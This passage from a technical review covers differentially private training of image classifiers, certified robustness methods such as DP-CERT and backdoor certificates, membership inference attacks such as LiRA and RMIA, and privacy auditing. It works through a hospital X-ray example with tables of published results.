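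*Augment then Smooth* instead criticizes the approach on practical grounds, citing the extra network parts and the difficulty of adding newer adversarial training methods. It also cites a 2022 comparison by Tang and colleagues in which their own method performed best on CIFAR-10 and SecureSGD, not StoBatch, came second.

### Noise during training

Post-processing makes it possible to smooth a network already trained with DP-SGD, but this shortcut works badly on CIFAR-10. With s = 0.25, a private network in *Augment then Smooth* had 89.7% clean accuracy but only 3.3% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25.

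Most of the failure has little to do with privacy. An ordinary network with 94.8% clean accuracy also certified only 9.5% of the images, and on MNIST the private network certified more than the ordinary one. Neither network had seen noisy images in training. Noise with s = 0.25 typically has an ℓ2 length of about 14 across the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, so the network classifies images unlike any in its training data. At s = 0.5, both networks certified just under 10%, the score a ten-class model would get by giving every noisy image the same label.

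Private training may still make some images harder to certify. On MNIST, the private network's test images fell into two groups, one of which had very large input gradients. *Augment then Smooth* attributes this to clipping, which reduces the influence of hard examples, so the network never learns them properly. A variant of DP-SGD that gives hard examples more weight reduced this effect slightly, but it certified even fewer CIFAR-10 images at s = 0.25 (2.8%).

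DP-CERT, the method that *Augment then Smooth* proposes, trains privately on altered copies of each image as well as the original. It comes in four versions:

- DP-Gaussian uses copies with random Gaussian noise.
- DP-SmoothAdv uses adversarial copies, made to fool the vote rather than a single prediction.
- DP-Stability uses Gaussian copies and penalises differences between the predictions on the original and on the copies.
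- DP-MACER uses Gaussian copies and penalises correctly classified images whose certified radius is too small.

In the table, the percentage before the slash is clean accuracy without smoothing, and the percentage after it is certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25. All private models have ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and s is 0.25. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks are small and trained from scratch. The CIFAR-10 network is a small vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet.

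| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1 / 83.6 | 89.3 / 55.5 | 94.8 / 9.5 |
| DP-SGD | 98.1 / 88.3 | 85.9 / 53.2 | 89.7 / 3.3 |
| DP-Gaussian | 98.1 / 95.7 | 84.8 / 75.8 | 87.6 / 41.8 |
| DP-SmoothAdv | 98.1 / 96.0 | 84.0 / 75.9 | 87.9 / 44.3 |
| DP-Stability | 97.9 / 95.9 | 84.2 / 75.7 | 88.5 / 41.6 |
| DP-MACER | 98.1 / 95.6 | 84.8 / 75.8 | 87.5 / 41.7 |

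On CIFAR-10, training on noisy copies raised certified accuracy from 3% to about 42% and lowered clean accuracy by about two points. One noisy copy per image was enough on CIFAR-10, and extra copies hardly helped on Fashion-MNIST. Adversarial copies added 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 at s = 0.25, but at s = 0.5 DP-SmoothAdv was the weakest of the four versions (31.9%, against 35.5% for DP-Gaussian). A hospital that only wants a certificate can therefore leave out adversarial training and avoid the extra computation. *Augment then Smooth* recommends DP-Gaussian for training from scratch and DP-Stability for fine-tuning.

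The right amount of noise depends on which alterations matter. The next table shows DP-Gaussian at three noise levels. Each cell gives certified accuracy at radius 0.25, then the average certified radius, which counts a misclassified image as zero.

| s | Largest possible radius | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 95.7% / 0.74 | 75.8% / 0.55 | 41.8% / 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 94.7% / 1.25 | 73.0% / 0.88 | 35.5% / 0.29 |
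| 1.0 | 3.2 | 85.6% / 1.26 | 65.4% / 1.10 | 25.4% / 0.30 |

On CIFAR-10, raising s from 0.25 to 1.0 lowers certified accuracy at the small radius by 16 points and barely increases the average radius. A perturbation that changes every pixel value by the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 1.74 on these images, more than twice the largest radius that s = 0.25 can certify. The certified accuracies therefore can't be compared with the robust accuracies at 8/255 in the joint experiments on adversarial training.

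DP-CERT did much better than earlier methods with the same ε. At a radius of 0.7 on CIFAR-10, its best version certified at least 2.5 times as many images as TransDenoiser, which adds a separate denoising network. But the figures for TransDenoiser, SecureSGD and StoBatch come from Tang and colleagues' TransDenoiser paper, not from new runs. TransDenoiser also used an older network, VGG16, so some of the gain may come from DP-CERT's newer network. The experiments don't include a network trained on noisy copies without differential privacy, so they don't show how much privacy lowers certified accuracy.

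### Certificates without voting

Smoothing needs thousands of passes through the network for each certificate. Béthune, Masséna and colleagues (2023), in *DP-SGD Without Clipping*, avoid this by building the network from layers that can't stretch distances, so moving the input by a distance r moves the vector of class scores by at most r. If the top score leads the next by a gap g, no alteration with an ℓ2 length below g/√2 can change the prediction. A gap of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64, the same as in the smoothing example, from a single pass and with no chance of a wrong estimate.

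The same restriction helps with privacy. When every layer has a known limit and the inputs are bounded, the gradient with respect to the weights also has a computable upper limit. Training can then skip clipping and scale the noise to that limit, which saves time and memory and removes the distortion from clipping. But actual gradients may be much shorter than the limit, making the noise larger than necessary. Across nine tabular datasets, the method came within about one point of DP-SGD on seven, was eight points worse on one and eight points better on the other. On CIFAR-10, Béthune and colleagues could certify predictions of private networks trained from scratch, but they had to trade off accuracy, privacy and certified radius.

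However, their reported ε values are not strict proofs. They shuffled the data but calculated ε as if they had sampled it randomly, and they left out the privacy loss from tuning. Both faults are in the accounting, not the method, and a hospital could correct them.

### When the attacker also alters the training data

DP-SGD's noise can certify predictions against changes to the training set. Suppose the hospital trains many networks with DP-SGD on the same X-rays, and 90% of them label an image "pneumonia". Differential privacy limits how far that share can fall if an attacker adds or removes one record. With ε = 3 and a negligible δ, the share could fall to about 4%, which is too low to certify the label. But the same procedure also satisfies smaller values of ε with larger values of δ, and using all of these pairs gives a tighter bound. For a procedure that behaves like a single addition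 of Gaussian noise, with ε = 3 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the share can't fall below about 71%.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses these curves to combine DP-SGD with randomised smoothing in one certificate. The certificate covers backdoor attacks, in which the attacker alters both the training data and the test image. Each vote comes from a newly trained network and a copy of the image with new noise added. Standard privacy software combines the two curves.

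The paper's CIFAR-10 runs used a noise multiplier of 3, batches of 128 images and a pre-trained ResNet-18. A rough calculation for eight passes through the data treats the whole run as one addition of Gaussian noise. By this calculation, a 90% vote would prove that the prediction withstands about 26 added or removed training images if the test image is unaltered. With s = 0.5 at prediction time, the prediction would withstand ten such changes together with an alteration of length 0.59 to the test image, or an alteration of length 0.64 if the training set is unchanged.

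These settings give a much stronger privacy guarantee than ε = 3, but only for one network. The certificate needs many networks trained on the same records, and their privacy losses add up. A hospital that wants this protection has to divide its privacy budget among all the networks that vote, which adds noise to each one and makes the votes less decisive.

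## What do membership inference tests show about the combined models?

Thakkar and colleagues found that a simple membership inference attack did little better than guessing against models trained with DP-Adv, and they conclude that DP-Adv is "as private as" DP-SGD. But the same attack did almost as badly against some models with no privacy protection, so the result is weak evidence that DP-Adv protects individual records.

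### One attack on four kinds of model

Thakkar and colleagues trained their four-layer network in four ways on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and MNIST. The private versions used ε = 3 on CIFAR-10 and ε = 1 on the other two datasets. Over 200 epochs of training, the team tracked the accuracy of an attack that applies a threshold to the model's confidence, similar to the one Song and colleagues used. The table gives the attack's accuracy on unaltered images, in per cent.

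| Training | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 72.19 | 54.87 | 50.80 |
| Adversarial training alone | 77.74 | 50.87 | 51.73 |
| DP-SGD alone | 50.23 | 50.58 | 50.01 |
| DP-Adv | 50.08 | 50.53 | 50.37 |

On CIFAR-10, the membership inference attack on the adversarially trained network became steadily more accurate as the network overfitted, and after about 100 epochs it was more accurate than the attack on the undefended network. With DP-Adv, training and test accuracy stayed close together and the attack's accuracy stayed near 50%. This is decent evidence that differential privacy removes the overfitting that adversarial training adds, along with the leakage that a simple threshold attack can detect.

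The results on the other two datasets are weak evidence about privacy. On Fashion-MNIST, the network with adversarial training alone leaked less than the one with no defence. Thakkar and colleagues attribute this to the adversarially trained network not having started to overfit, and think that more epochs might change the result. The attack was 50.87% accurate against that network and 50.53% accurate against the DP-Adv one. On MNIST, the attack was only 50.80% accurate even against the network with no defence, so a similar accuracy against a protected network can't show that it is private.

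Many differences in the table are also too small to interpret. If each test used 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, the standard error from chance alone would be about 0.35 percentage points.

The CIFAR-10 figures for DP-Adv are also not quite consistent. Thakkar and colleagues report that the attack recognised 99.1% of the members, and that 51.91% of the records it called members were members. If there were equal numbers of members and non-members, which is consistent with the other three CIFAR-10 results, those two figures imply an accuracy of about 53.6%, not the reported 50.08%. The membership advantage would then be 0.07 for DP-Adv and less than 0.01 for DP-SGD, and the two methods would no longer look equally private.

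Thakkar and colleagues also cite low F1 scores as a sign of privacy. The F1 score combines the share of members an attacker finds with the share of flagged records that are members. But an attacker who calls every record a member gets an F1 score of 66.7% without learning anything. On CIFAR-10, the attack scored 68.1% against DP-Adv and 55.7% against DP-SGD.

To look for group privacy problems, they attacked each CIFAR-10 class separately, using both unaltered and adversarially altered images. The attacks' accuracy was between about 50% and 52% for both DP-SGD and DP-Adv. With 1,000 test images per class, chance alone could produce most of that spread. A class is also the wrong kind of group for testing group privacy. The hospital would instead have to train some networks with all of one patient's X-rays and others with none, then check whether an attacker can tell the two kinds apart.

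### What an accuracy near 50% can hide

Suppose that a training set has 50,000 members and that the test adds 50,000 non-members. An attack recognises 50 of the members with certainty and tosses a coin for everyone else. It is right about those 50, about half of the other 49,950 members and about half of the non-members:

$$\frac{50 + 24{,}975 + 25{,}000}{100{,}000} = 50.025\%$$

A membership inference attack can have an accuracy of about 50.03%, close to random guessing, even when it fully exposes 50 members. By the same arithmetic, an accuracy of 50.08% could include 160 fully exposed members. The formal guarantee of DP-Adv makes identifying members with such certainty extremely unlikely, but the test result alone doesn't rule it out.

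This attack only slightly raises the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, the measure that Carlini and colleagues recommend. If the attacker flags the 50 members she is sure of and a random 0.1% of everyone else, she flags about 100 members and 50 non-members. Her true positive rate is then 0.2% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

The measure works much better when more records are at risk. It can also reverse a ranking based on accuracy. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (2025) compared attacks on CIFAR-100 and found that Attack-R was 87.9% accurate but identified no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while another attack was 71.5% accurate and identified 16.7% of members at the same rate.

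### Attacks calibrated to each record

Thakkar and colleagues used one threshold for all records, whereas LiRA fits separate bell curves for each. It first converts the model's probability p for the true label to a logit, φ = ln(p/(1 − p)), because logits follow a bell curve much more closely than probabilities or losses do. From the shadow models, the attacker estimates the mean and variance of φ for networks trained with the record (μ₁ and v₁) and without it (μ₀ and v₀). She then computes

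$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\varphi \mid \mu_1, v_1)}{\mathcal{N}(\varphi \mid \mu_0, v_0)}$$

and guesses "member" if Λ is large enough.

For example, suppose the hospital's network gives the applicant's X-ray a probability of 0.99, so φ is 4.6. Her X-ray is unusual, and its φ averages 5 in networks trained with it and 2 in networks trained without it. If both variances are 1, Λ is about 27, which is strong evidence that she was a patient. For an easy X-ray with averages of 5 and 4.5, the same probability gives a Λ of 0.9, which is no evidence of membership, but a test with a single threshold on confidence would give the same answer for both X-rays.

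Carlini and colleagues compared attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, using 256 shadow models. LiRA was 63.8% accurate and the loss threshold 59.4%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of the members, the loss threshold 0.0%, and an attack with a separate threshold for each class 0.1%. Calibrating by class therefore does not replace calibrating by record, as LiRA does.

They also added LiRA's parts one at a time. Setting a separate threshold for each record raised the true positive rate from 0.0% to 1.7%, using logits raised it to 1.9%, and using the bell curves raised it to 5.6%. Querying the model with mirrored and shifted copies of the image raised it to the final 8.4%.

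LiRA's main drawback is the cost of its shadow models. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, propose an attack called RMIA that needs far fewer of them. It compares the record x with many other records z from the same population. Let f(x) be the target model's probability for the true label of x, and let $\bar f(x)$ be the average probability that the shadow models give it. For each z, the attacker computes

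$$R(x,z) = \frac{f(x)/\bar f(x)}{f(z)/\bar f(z)}$$

RMIA's score is the share of the records z for which R is at least 1, or some higher threshold. (Zarifzadeh and colleagues call this threshold γ, but it has nothing to do with the perturbation budget.)

If the hospital's network gives the applicant's X-ray a probability of 0.99 and the shadow models give it 0.80 on average, the ratio is 1.24. Another patient's X-ray, with 0.95 and 0.93, has a ratio of 1.02. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives an R of 1.21, which is above a threshold of 1, so this comparison counts as a vote for membership. At that threshold, an attacker who wants a false positive rate of about 0.1% flags only records that get a membership vote in at least 99.9% of their comparisons.

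The next table shows Zarifzadeh and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results. The number before the slash is the AUC, the probability (in per cent) that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. The number after it is the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.01%. No shadow models were trained on the record under attack in the first three rows, but half of them were in the last row.

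| Shadow models | LiRA | RMIA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.2 / 0.48 | 68.6 / 1.19 |
| 4 | 54.6 / 0.97 | 71.0 / 2.91 |
| 127 | 55.2 / 1.37 | 71.7 / 4.18 |
| 254 | 72.0 / 3.39 | 72.3 / 4.31 |

RMIA has a large lead in the first three rows, whatever the number of shadow models, and a much smaller lead in the last row, where the attacker could train half of the shadow models on the record. However, the first three rows may understate LiRA's performance. Carlini and colleagues found that offline LiRA was at most 20% weaker than online LiRA at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but Zarifzadeh and colleagues could not reproduce this, even with the original code.

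Later comparisons don't agree on which attack is strongest. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* reports these true positive rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%, where IMIA is the paper's own attack:

| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMIA | 1.36% | 3.53% | 10.92% | 39.71% |
| LiRA | 2.24% | 7.61% | 11.12% | 50.17% |
| IMIA | 2.94% | 7.89% | 13.92% | 54.55% |

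LiRA's average accuracy in the same experiments was 57.1% on MNIST and 62.5% on Fashion-MNIST. The threshold attack of Thakkar and colleagues was 50.8% and 54.9% accurate on their undefended networks. The gap suggests that models trained on these easy datasets can leak more than can be detected with a single threshold, although some of it may be due to differences between the networks rather than to LiRA being the stronger attack.

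In September 2026, *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) still described LiRA as widely regarded as the closest practical approximation to a record's true vulnerability, and RMIA as comparable in power while needing less compute. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* found LiRA much less effective and less reproducible under realistic conditions than earlier work had suggested. Real attackers may not know the training settings, the data distribution or the share of members among their candidates, and *ImpMIA* (2025) tests attacks under all three kinds of uncertainty. A hospital that wants to know how much its network could leak should still assume the attacker knows all three, since it can't control what an attacker knows.

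### The most vulnerable records

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr argue in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* that even LiRA can mislead if the tester averages its results over the whole dataset. Their extreme example is a "name and shame" defence that publishes whether one particular person is in the training set and reveals nothing about anyone else. On a test with |D| records, no attack's true positive rate against this defence can exceed its false positive rate by more than 1/|D|, so the tester can make the defence look as private as she likes by testing more records.

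The problem also occurs with real models. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 networks trained on random halves of the CIFAR-10 training set to measure LiRA's success on each image. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the true positive rate was about 4% over the whole dataset and 99.9% for the most vulnerable image. The images most at risk were mislabelled, ambiguous or atypical, such as a boat on land. In the hospital's case, the scans most at risk could be wrongly labelled or come from patients with rare conditions.

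Most testers can't train 20,000 networks, so Aerni and colleagues use canaries, which are records chosen to be about as vulnerable as the most vulnerable real ones. They gave 500 images random wrong labels and trained 64 networks, each on the rest of the data plus a random half of the canaries. A network can't learn a random label from other images, so it gives that label a high probability only if it has memorised the canary. LiRA's success on the canaries closely matched its success on the most vulnerable image. Testing the 500 most vulnerable real images gave a true positive rate of only 63%, because vulnerability drops quickly after the first few.

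Aerni and colleagues re-examined five defences that offer no formal guarantee, using canaries and attacks adapted to each defence. The true positive rates were between 2 and more than 50 times as high as on randomly chosen images. LiRA identified 72.2% of the mislabelled canaries for a defence that trains its final network only on synthetic images, although that defence had looked among the most private of the five.

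DP-SGD did much better. Aerni and colleagues tuned it for high accuracy and accepted formal privacy guarantees that are meaningless. At 91% test accuracy and an ε above 10⁸, it leaked at most about a fifth as much as the other defences with similar accuracy. Carlini and colleagues had also found that very little noise reduced LiRA to guessing on CIFAR-10 when the clipping norm was large, although they did not use canaries. Much weaker privacy settings than those of Thakkar and colleagues can therefore defeat a much stronger attack, at least when the network is not adversarially trained.

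### What a fair test would contain

A fair test would compare DP-Adv with DP-SGD at the same ε and clean accuracy, if possible, on records that are easy to expose. Their guarantees are the same, but DP-Adv's actual leakage may come closer to the limit because its gradients are usually longer. For the hospital, such a test could go as follows:

1. Choose 500 X-rays as canaries and give them wrong labels. With only two classes, the wrong label is always the opposite one, so the tester should check on undefended networks that these canaries really are easy to expose. Adding unusual scans from other sources would cover other kinds of vulnerable record.
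2. Train 64 networks with each method, putting every canary into a random half of them. Include undefended networks and networks with adversarial training alone. If the attack fails against these too, it is too weak to test the private ones.
3. Attack each network with LiRA, using the other 63 as shadow models. These must have the same training method and settings as the target.
4. Query each network with the original image, mirrored and shifted copies where these make medical sense, and adversarial versions at several budgets.
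5. Report the true positive rate on the canaries at a false positive rate of 0.1%, with its statistical uncertainty.

Each method then yields 32,000 guesses, half of them about non-members, so a false positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to 16 false alarms. With only 16 networks, the same rate would correspond to four false alarms, and the result would depend heavily on luck. RMIA could replace LiRA when few shadow models are available, but fewer networks would still mean fewer guesses. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a software library for privacy audits, includes both attacks.

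The adversarial queries in step 4 matter because a robust network may respond similarly to members and non-members on original images but differently on altered ones. LiRA can handle these queries as it handles mirrored copies, by fitting a bell curve with one dimension per query. The attacker must run PGD separately on the target and every shadow model, since each network has its own weak points. PGD may also fail because of gradient masking, in which case low leakage on adversarial inputs would be weak evidence of privacy. A query that needs no gradients, such as the size of the alteration that the boundary attack needs to change the label, would avoid this problem.

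Adversarial examples make poor canaries, however. Aerni and colleagues left them out of their DP-SGD tests because training on many of them at once is a weak form of adversarial training. The network may then correctly classify even canaries it has never seen, which makes members harder to distinguish from non-members. The problem should be worse with DP-Adv, which trains on adversarial examples throughout.

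With ten attack steps, a DP-Adv training step takes nearly 12 times as long as an ordinary one, so training the 64 networks for the full test would take about as long as training 760 ordinary ones. The hospital could shorten the training by using fewer attack steps, but it would then be testing a different procedure from the one it plans to use.

A DP-Adv network with ε = 3 would probably do well even in this test, because DP-SGD protects well even at far larger values of ε. But Thakkar and colleagues' network classified only 43% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and few developers would deploy it. The test would be more informative at a larger ε, where the combined model is accurate enough to use and its formal guarantee gives less information about the actual risk.

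## How far does a formal guarantee go beyond a passed test?

A formal guarantee limits every membership inference attack on every record, including attacks not yet invented, whereas a passed test shows only that one attack failed on the records tested. But the guarantee can be weak. At ε = 3 it allows an attack accuracy of up to 95%, although Thakkar and colleagues measured about 50% against a DP-Adv model with that ε. Privacy audits, which turn attack results into lower bounds on ε, can narrow this gap.

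### From ε to attack success

The limits on an attack follow from the definition of differential privacy. Let S be the set of trained networks that lead the employer to guess "member" for the applicant's X-ray. The true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that training with her X-ray produces a network in S. The false positive rate (FPR) is the same probability for training without it. The definition therefore gives

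$$\mathrm{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR} + \delta$$

It also applies to the networks outside S, with the two datasets exchanged:

$$1-\mathrm{FPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,(1-\mathrm{TPR}) + \delta$$

When members and non-members are equally likely, accuracy is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}+\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

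The middle columns of the table give these limits for δ near zero. The last column assumes a procedure that adds Gaussian noise once and has the stated ε at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| ε | Highest accuracy | Highest advantage | Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | Highest accuracy, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.46 | 0.27% | 55% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.76 | 0.74% | 60% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.91 | 2.0% | 64% |
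| 8 | 99.97% | 0.999 | 99.97% | 80% |

Suppose the employer checks his list of 100,000 people, 10,000 of them members, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. He flags about 90 non-members. At ε = 3 he can expect to flag at most about 200 members, so at best 69% of his flags are correct. At ε = 1 the limits are 27 members and 23%. At ε = 8 the guarantee hardly restricts him.

Unlike an average over a test set, these limits apply to each patient separately, however unusual her X-ray is.

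For DP-SGD, the general limit on attack accuracy is much too loose. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) points out that two procedures with the same ε and δ can allow very different combinations of error rates. An attack could reach 95.3% accuracy at ε = 3 only if the procedure leaked information like randomised response, which reports a yes-or-no answer truthfully with probability $e^\varepsilon/(e^\varepsilon+1)$ and falsely otherwise. Gaussian noise with the same ε and δ limits every attack to about 64%.

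DP-SGD adds noise many times and samples its batches, so the Gaussian column is only a rough guide to it. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, give a limit for DP-SGD itself. It uses the Rényi privacy loss at order 2, which for T steps is at most

$$R = T\ln\left(1+q^2\left(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1\right)\right), \qquad \text{accuracy} \le \frac12+\frac12\sqrt{\frac{e^{R}-1}{e^{R}+3}}$$

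For the hospital's run with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, R is 0.064 and no attack can be more than 56.4% accurate. The same run has ε ≈ 1.26, and the general formula based on ε gives a limit of 77.9%. The 56.4% limit also applies to DP-Adv, because its privacy accounting is the same as DP-SGD's. A hospital can therefore make a stronger claim about its model by calculating the limit from the training settings than by quoting ε.

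### Why a model with ε = 3 can test at 50%

Summarizing privacy with a single ε and δ is crude, which explains much of the gap between 50% and 95%. The attack may also be weak, and a weak attack can fail even against training that gives almost no protection. In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) found that existing attacks did poorly against DP-SGD, but also against training that clipped the gradients without adding noise, which carries no formal guarantee. When Nasr, Hayes and colleagues audited clipping-only training on CIFAR-10 with a better attack, they obtained lower bounds on ε between 23 and 41, depending on the clipping norm.

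The test may also have left out the records that leak most. Differential privacy covers every possible record in every possible dataset, including a mislabelled scan of a rare disease among thousands of routine scans, which is much harder to protect than most test records.

Finally, the privacy accounting may overstate what a real attacker can learn. The standard analysis of DP-SGD assumes an attacker who sees the weights after every step and can insert any gradient. The employer sees only the trained network's answers. The hospital's network may leak much less to him than its ε allows, but there was no general way to prove this for deep networks when *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) studied the problem.

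Nasr, Song and colleagues tested six attackers with increasing powers. At ε = 4, an ordinary membership inference attack on CIFAR-10 gave a lower bound on ε of only 0.31. Stronger attackers could insert a specially made image, see the intermediate weights, change the inserted image during training, and insert gradients directly. The strongest attacker also chose the rest of the dataset, so that the other records had gradients near zero, which didn't hide the inserted one. With this attacker, the lower bound rose to 3.6.

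The accounting is therefore nearly exact for the attacker it assumes. Proving a much smaller ε for the same algorithm would require restricting what the attacker can see or do. Nasr, Song and colleagues thought a large gap would probably remain for realistic attackers, but accepted that stronger attacks might narrow it.

### How an audit produces a lower bound

A proof gives an upper limit on ε, and an audit gives a lower one. The true ε, meaning the smallest value for which the definition holds at a given δ, lies between them if the proof applies to the program and the audit's statistics are sound. The basic audit works as follows:

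1. Choose a dataset and a canary, such as an X-ray with the wrong label.
2. Train many networks with the canary and many without it.
3. Calculate a score for each network, such as its loss on the canary, and guess "present" if the score passes a threshold. Choose the threshold on separate networks.
4. Count the true and false positives. Calculate a lower confidence limit for the true positive rate and an upper one for the false positive rate, usually by the Clopper-Pearson method, which uses exact binomial probabilities.
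5. Put the two limits into the inequalities for differential privacy.

Writing $\mathrm{TPR}_L$ and $\mathrm{FPR}_U$ for the confidence limits, the last step gives

$$\varepsilon \ge \max\left\{0,\; \ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR}_L-\delta}{\mathrm{FPR}_U},\; \ln\frac{1-\mathrm{FPR}_U-\delta}{1-\mathrm{TPR}_L}\right\}$$

*Canaries in the Bank* (2026) uses the same formula to audit the protection of whole users, who may each contribute several records.

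For example, suppose the hospital trains 1,000 networks with the canary and 1,000 without it, at a claimed ε of 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The attack flags 60 of the first group and 10 of the second. The measured rates are 6% and 1%, and their ratio suggests an ε of ln 6, or about 1.8. But the false positive rate could be as high as 1.83%, and the true positive rate as low as 4.61%. With at least 95% confidence, then,

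$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{0.0461-0.00001}{0.0183} \approx 0.92$$

The other expression in the formula gives only 0.03. The audit would refute a claim of ε = 0.5. It is consistent with ε = 3 but doesn't confirm it, because a different canary or attack might have given a bound above 3.

The attack in this example is only 52.5% accurate. Most of the evidence comes from the ratio between two small rates, which accuracy alone would not show.

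The number of networks also limits how high a lower bound on ε an audit can give. With 1,000 networks on each side, even a membership inference attack that never makes a mistake gives a bound of only 5.60, so the basic method can't test whether a claim of ε = 8 is tight. DP-Adv with ten attack steps takes nearly 12 times as long as ordinary training because of the attack steps and the slower private gradients, so training the 2,000 networks would take about as long as training 24,000 ordinary ones.

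### Audits with fewer training runs

An auditor can get more out of the same counts if she knows what kind of noise the program should add. For Gaussian noise, the two error rates determine a single number

$$\mu \ge \Phi^{-1}(1-\mathrm{FPR}_U)-\Phi^{-1}(1-\mathrm{TPR}_L)$$

which measures how far apart the noise distributions with and without the canary are, in standard deviations. The counts in the example give μ ≥ 0.41, which corresponds to ε ≈ 1.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, compared with 0.92 from the basic method. The higher figure depends on the assumption about the noise. If the program is faulty the figure may be wrong, but a value above the claimed ε is still evidence that the program doesn't do what it should.

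Nasr, Hayes and colleagues used this approach and reduced the number of training runs to two. Their auditor observes every step of training. She plants a gradient of length C with only one nonzero coordinate, then measures how strongly the noisy sum of gradients points in that direction, with and without the planted gradient. Each step gives a new observation for both cases, so a run with thousands of steps replaces thousands of trained networks. She then combines the per-step results into an ε for the whole run.

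Steinke and colleagues reduced the number to one run by planting many canaries:

1. Flip a fair coin for each canary to decide whether it goes into the training set.
2. Train one network and give each canary a score.
3. Guess "included" for the highest scores and "excluded" for the lowest, and make no guess about the rest.
4. Count the correct guesses.

If training is ε-differentially private with δ = 0, each guess is correct with probability at most $e^\varepsilon/(e^\varepsilon+1)$. This holds even if the auditor already knows how the earlier coins fell, because seeing the network can change the odds for any one coin by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. The number of correct guesses therefore can't systematically exceed the number of heads in as many tosses of a coin that lands heads with that maximum probability. If 80 of 100 guesses are correct, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence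 that ε is at least 0.96. A δ above zero requires a small correction.

Auditors had attacked many records in one model before, but they had to assume that the results were independent. Steinke and colleagues' proof removes this assumption, so the hospital can audit the network it plans to use. The canaries do affect that network, however. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, adding 5,000 canaries lowered accuracy from 78% to 76%.

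Some audit software reports a more conservative estimate of ε that is easy to mistake for a lower bound. One method in *PrivacyGuard* calculates confidence intervals at many thresholds and reports the highest upper end. This estimate may be a sensible warning about possible leakage, but it can exceed the true ε by chance, so it shouldn't count as proof of a violation.

### What audits have found

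Audit results depend heavily on what the auditor can see and control. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, made audits of the finished model much stronger by starting training from specially chosen weights. The proof for DP-SGD holds for any starting weights, so the guarantee covers these too. The table compares their results with earlier ones, all for CIFAR-10.

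| Audit | What the auditor sees and controls | Proven ε | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, 2021 | Final model, ordinary image | 4 | 0.31 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | Final model, planted image | 8 | about 1.6 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | Every step, planted gradients | 8 | 7.09 |
| Steinke and colleagues | Every step, planted gradients, one run | 8 | 3.5 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | Final model, chosen starting weights | 10 | 4.96 |
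| Same, with only 1,000 training records | Final model, chosen starting weights | 10 | 6.95 |

A Bayesian estimate gave the bound of 7.09, and the more conservative Clopper-Pearson method gave 5.80 for the same setting. Both used an ordinary dataset, so the accounting can be nearly tight without the artificial data used in the 2021 study.

The gap between 1.6 and 7.09 at the same ε shows how much an attacker gains from seeing every step and choosing the gradients, but not that a finished model is safe. Annamalai and De Cristofaro's results suggest that part of the gap came from weak attacks, though an attacker wouldn't have the advantage used in their work if the hospital started training from random or public weights.

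Audits can also expose faulty programs. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) examined the published code for backpropagation clipping, a method that had reached 98.9% accuracy on MNIST with a claimed ε of 0.21, about thirty times better than the best earlier results. They gave an MNIST test image a wrong label and a checkerboard pattern in one corner, then trained 100,000 networks with it and 100,000 without it.

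The attack correctly flagged 4,922 of the networks trained with the image and wrongly flagged 174 of the others, which implies with near certainty that ε was above 2.79. About 1,000 networks would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence. The program had made a common mistake, dividing by the batch size once too often when it set the noise. With batches of 4,096 images, this made the noise thousands of times too small.

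This attack was 52.4% accurate, below the 55.2% limit at ε = 0.21, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would have found nothing wrong. Tramèr and colleagues also note that a failed attack on their chosen image would not have confirmed the claim, because the guarantee has to hold for all images.

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues planted errors in DP-SGD to see which ones their audit could catch. It detected gradient clipping after averaging instead of before, noise drawn from only 100 possible patterns, and noise that was slightly too small. They warn that the audit would probably miss errors in how the program samples its batches.

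### Recent audits and the missing one

*Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) and *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) both address the accuracy of single-run audits. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) proposes auditing without a dedicated run. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) cites both of these 2026 papers. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) applies auditing to differential privacy software libraries.

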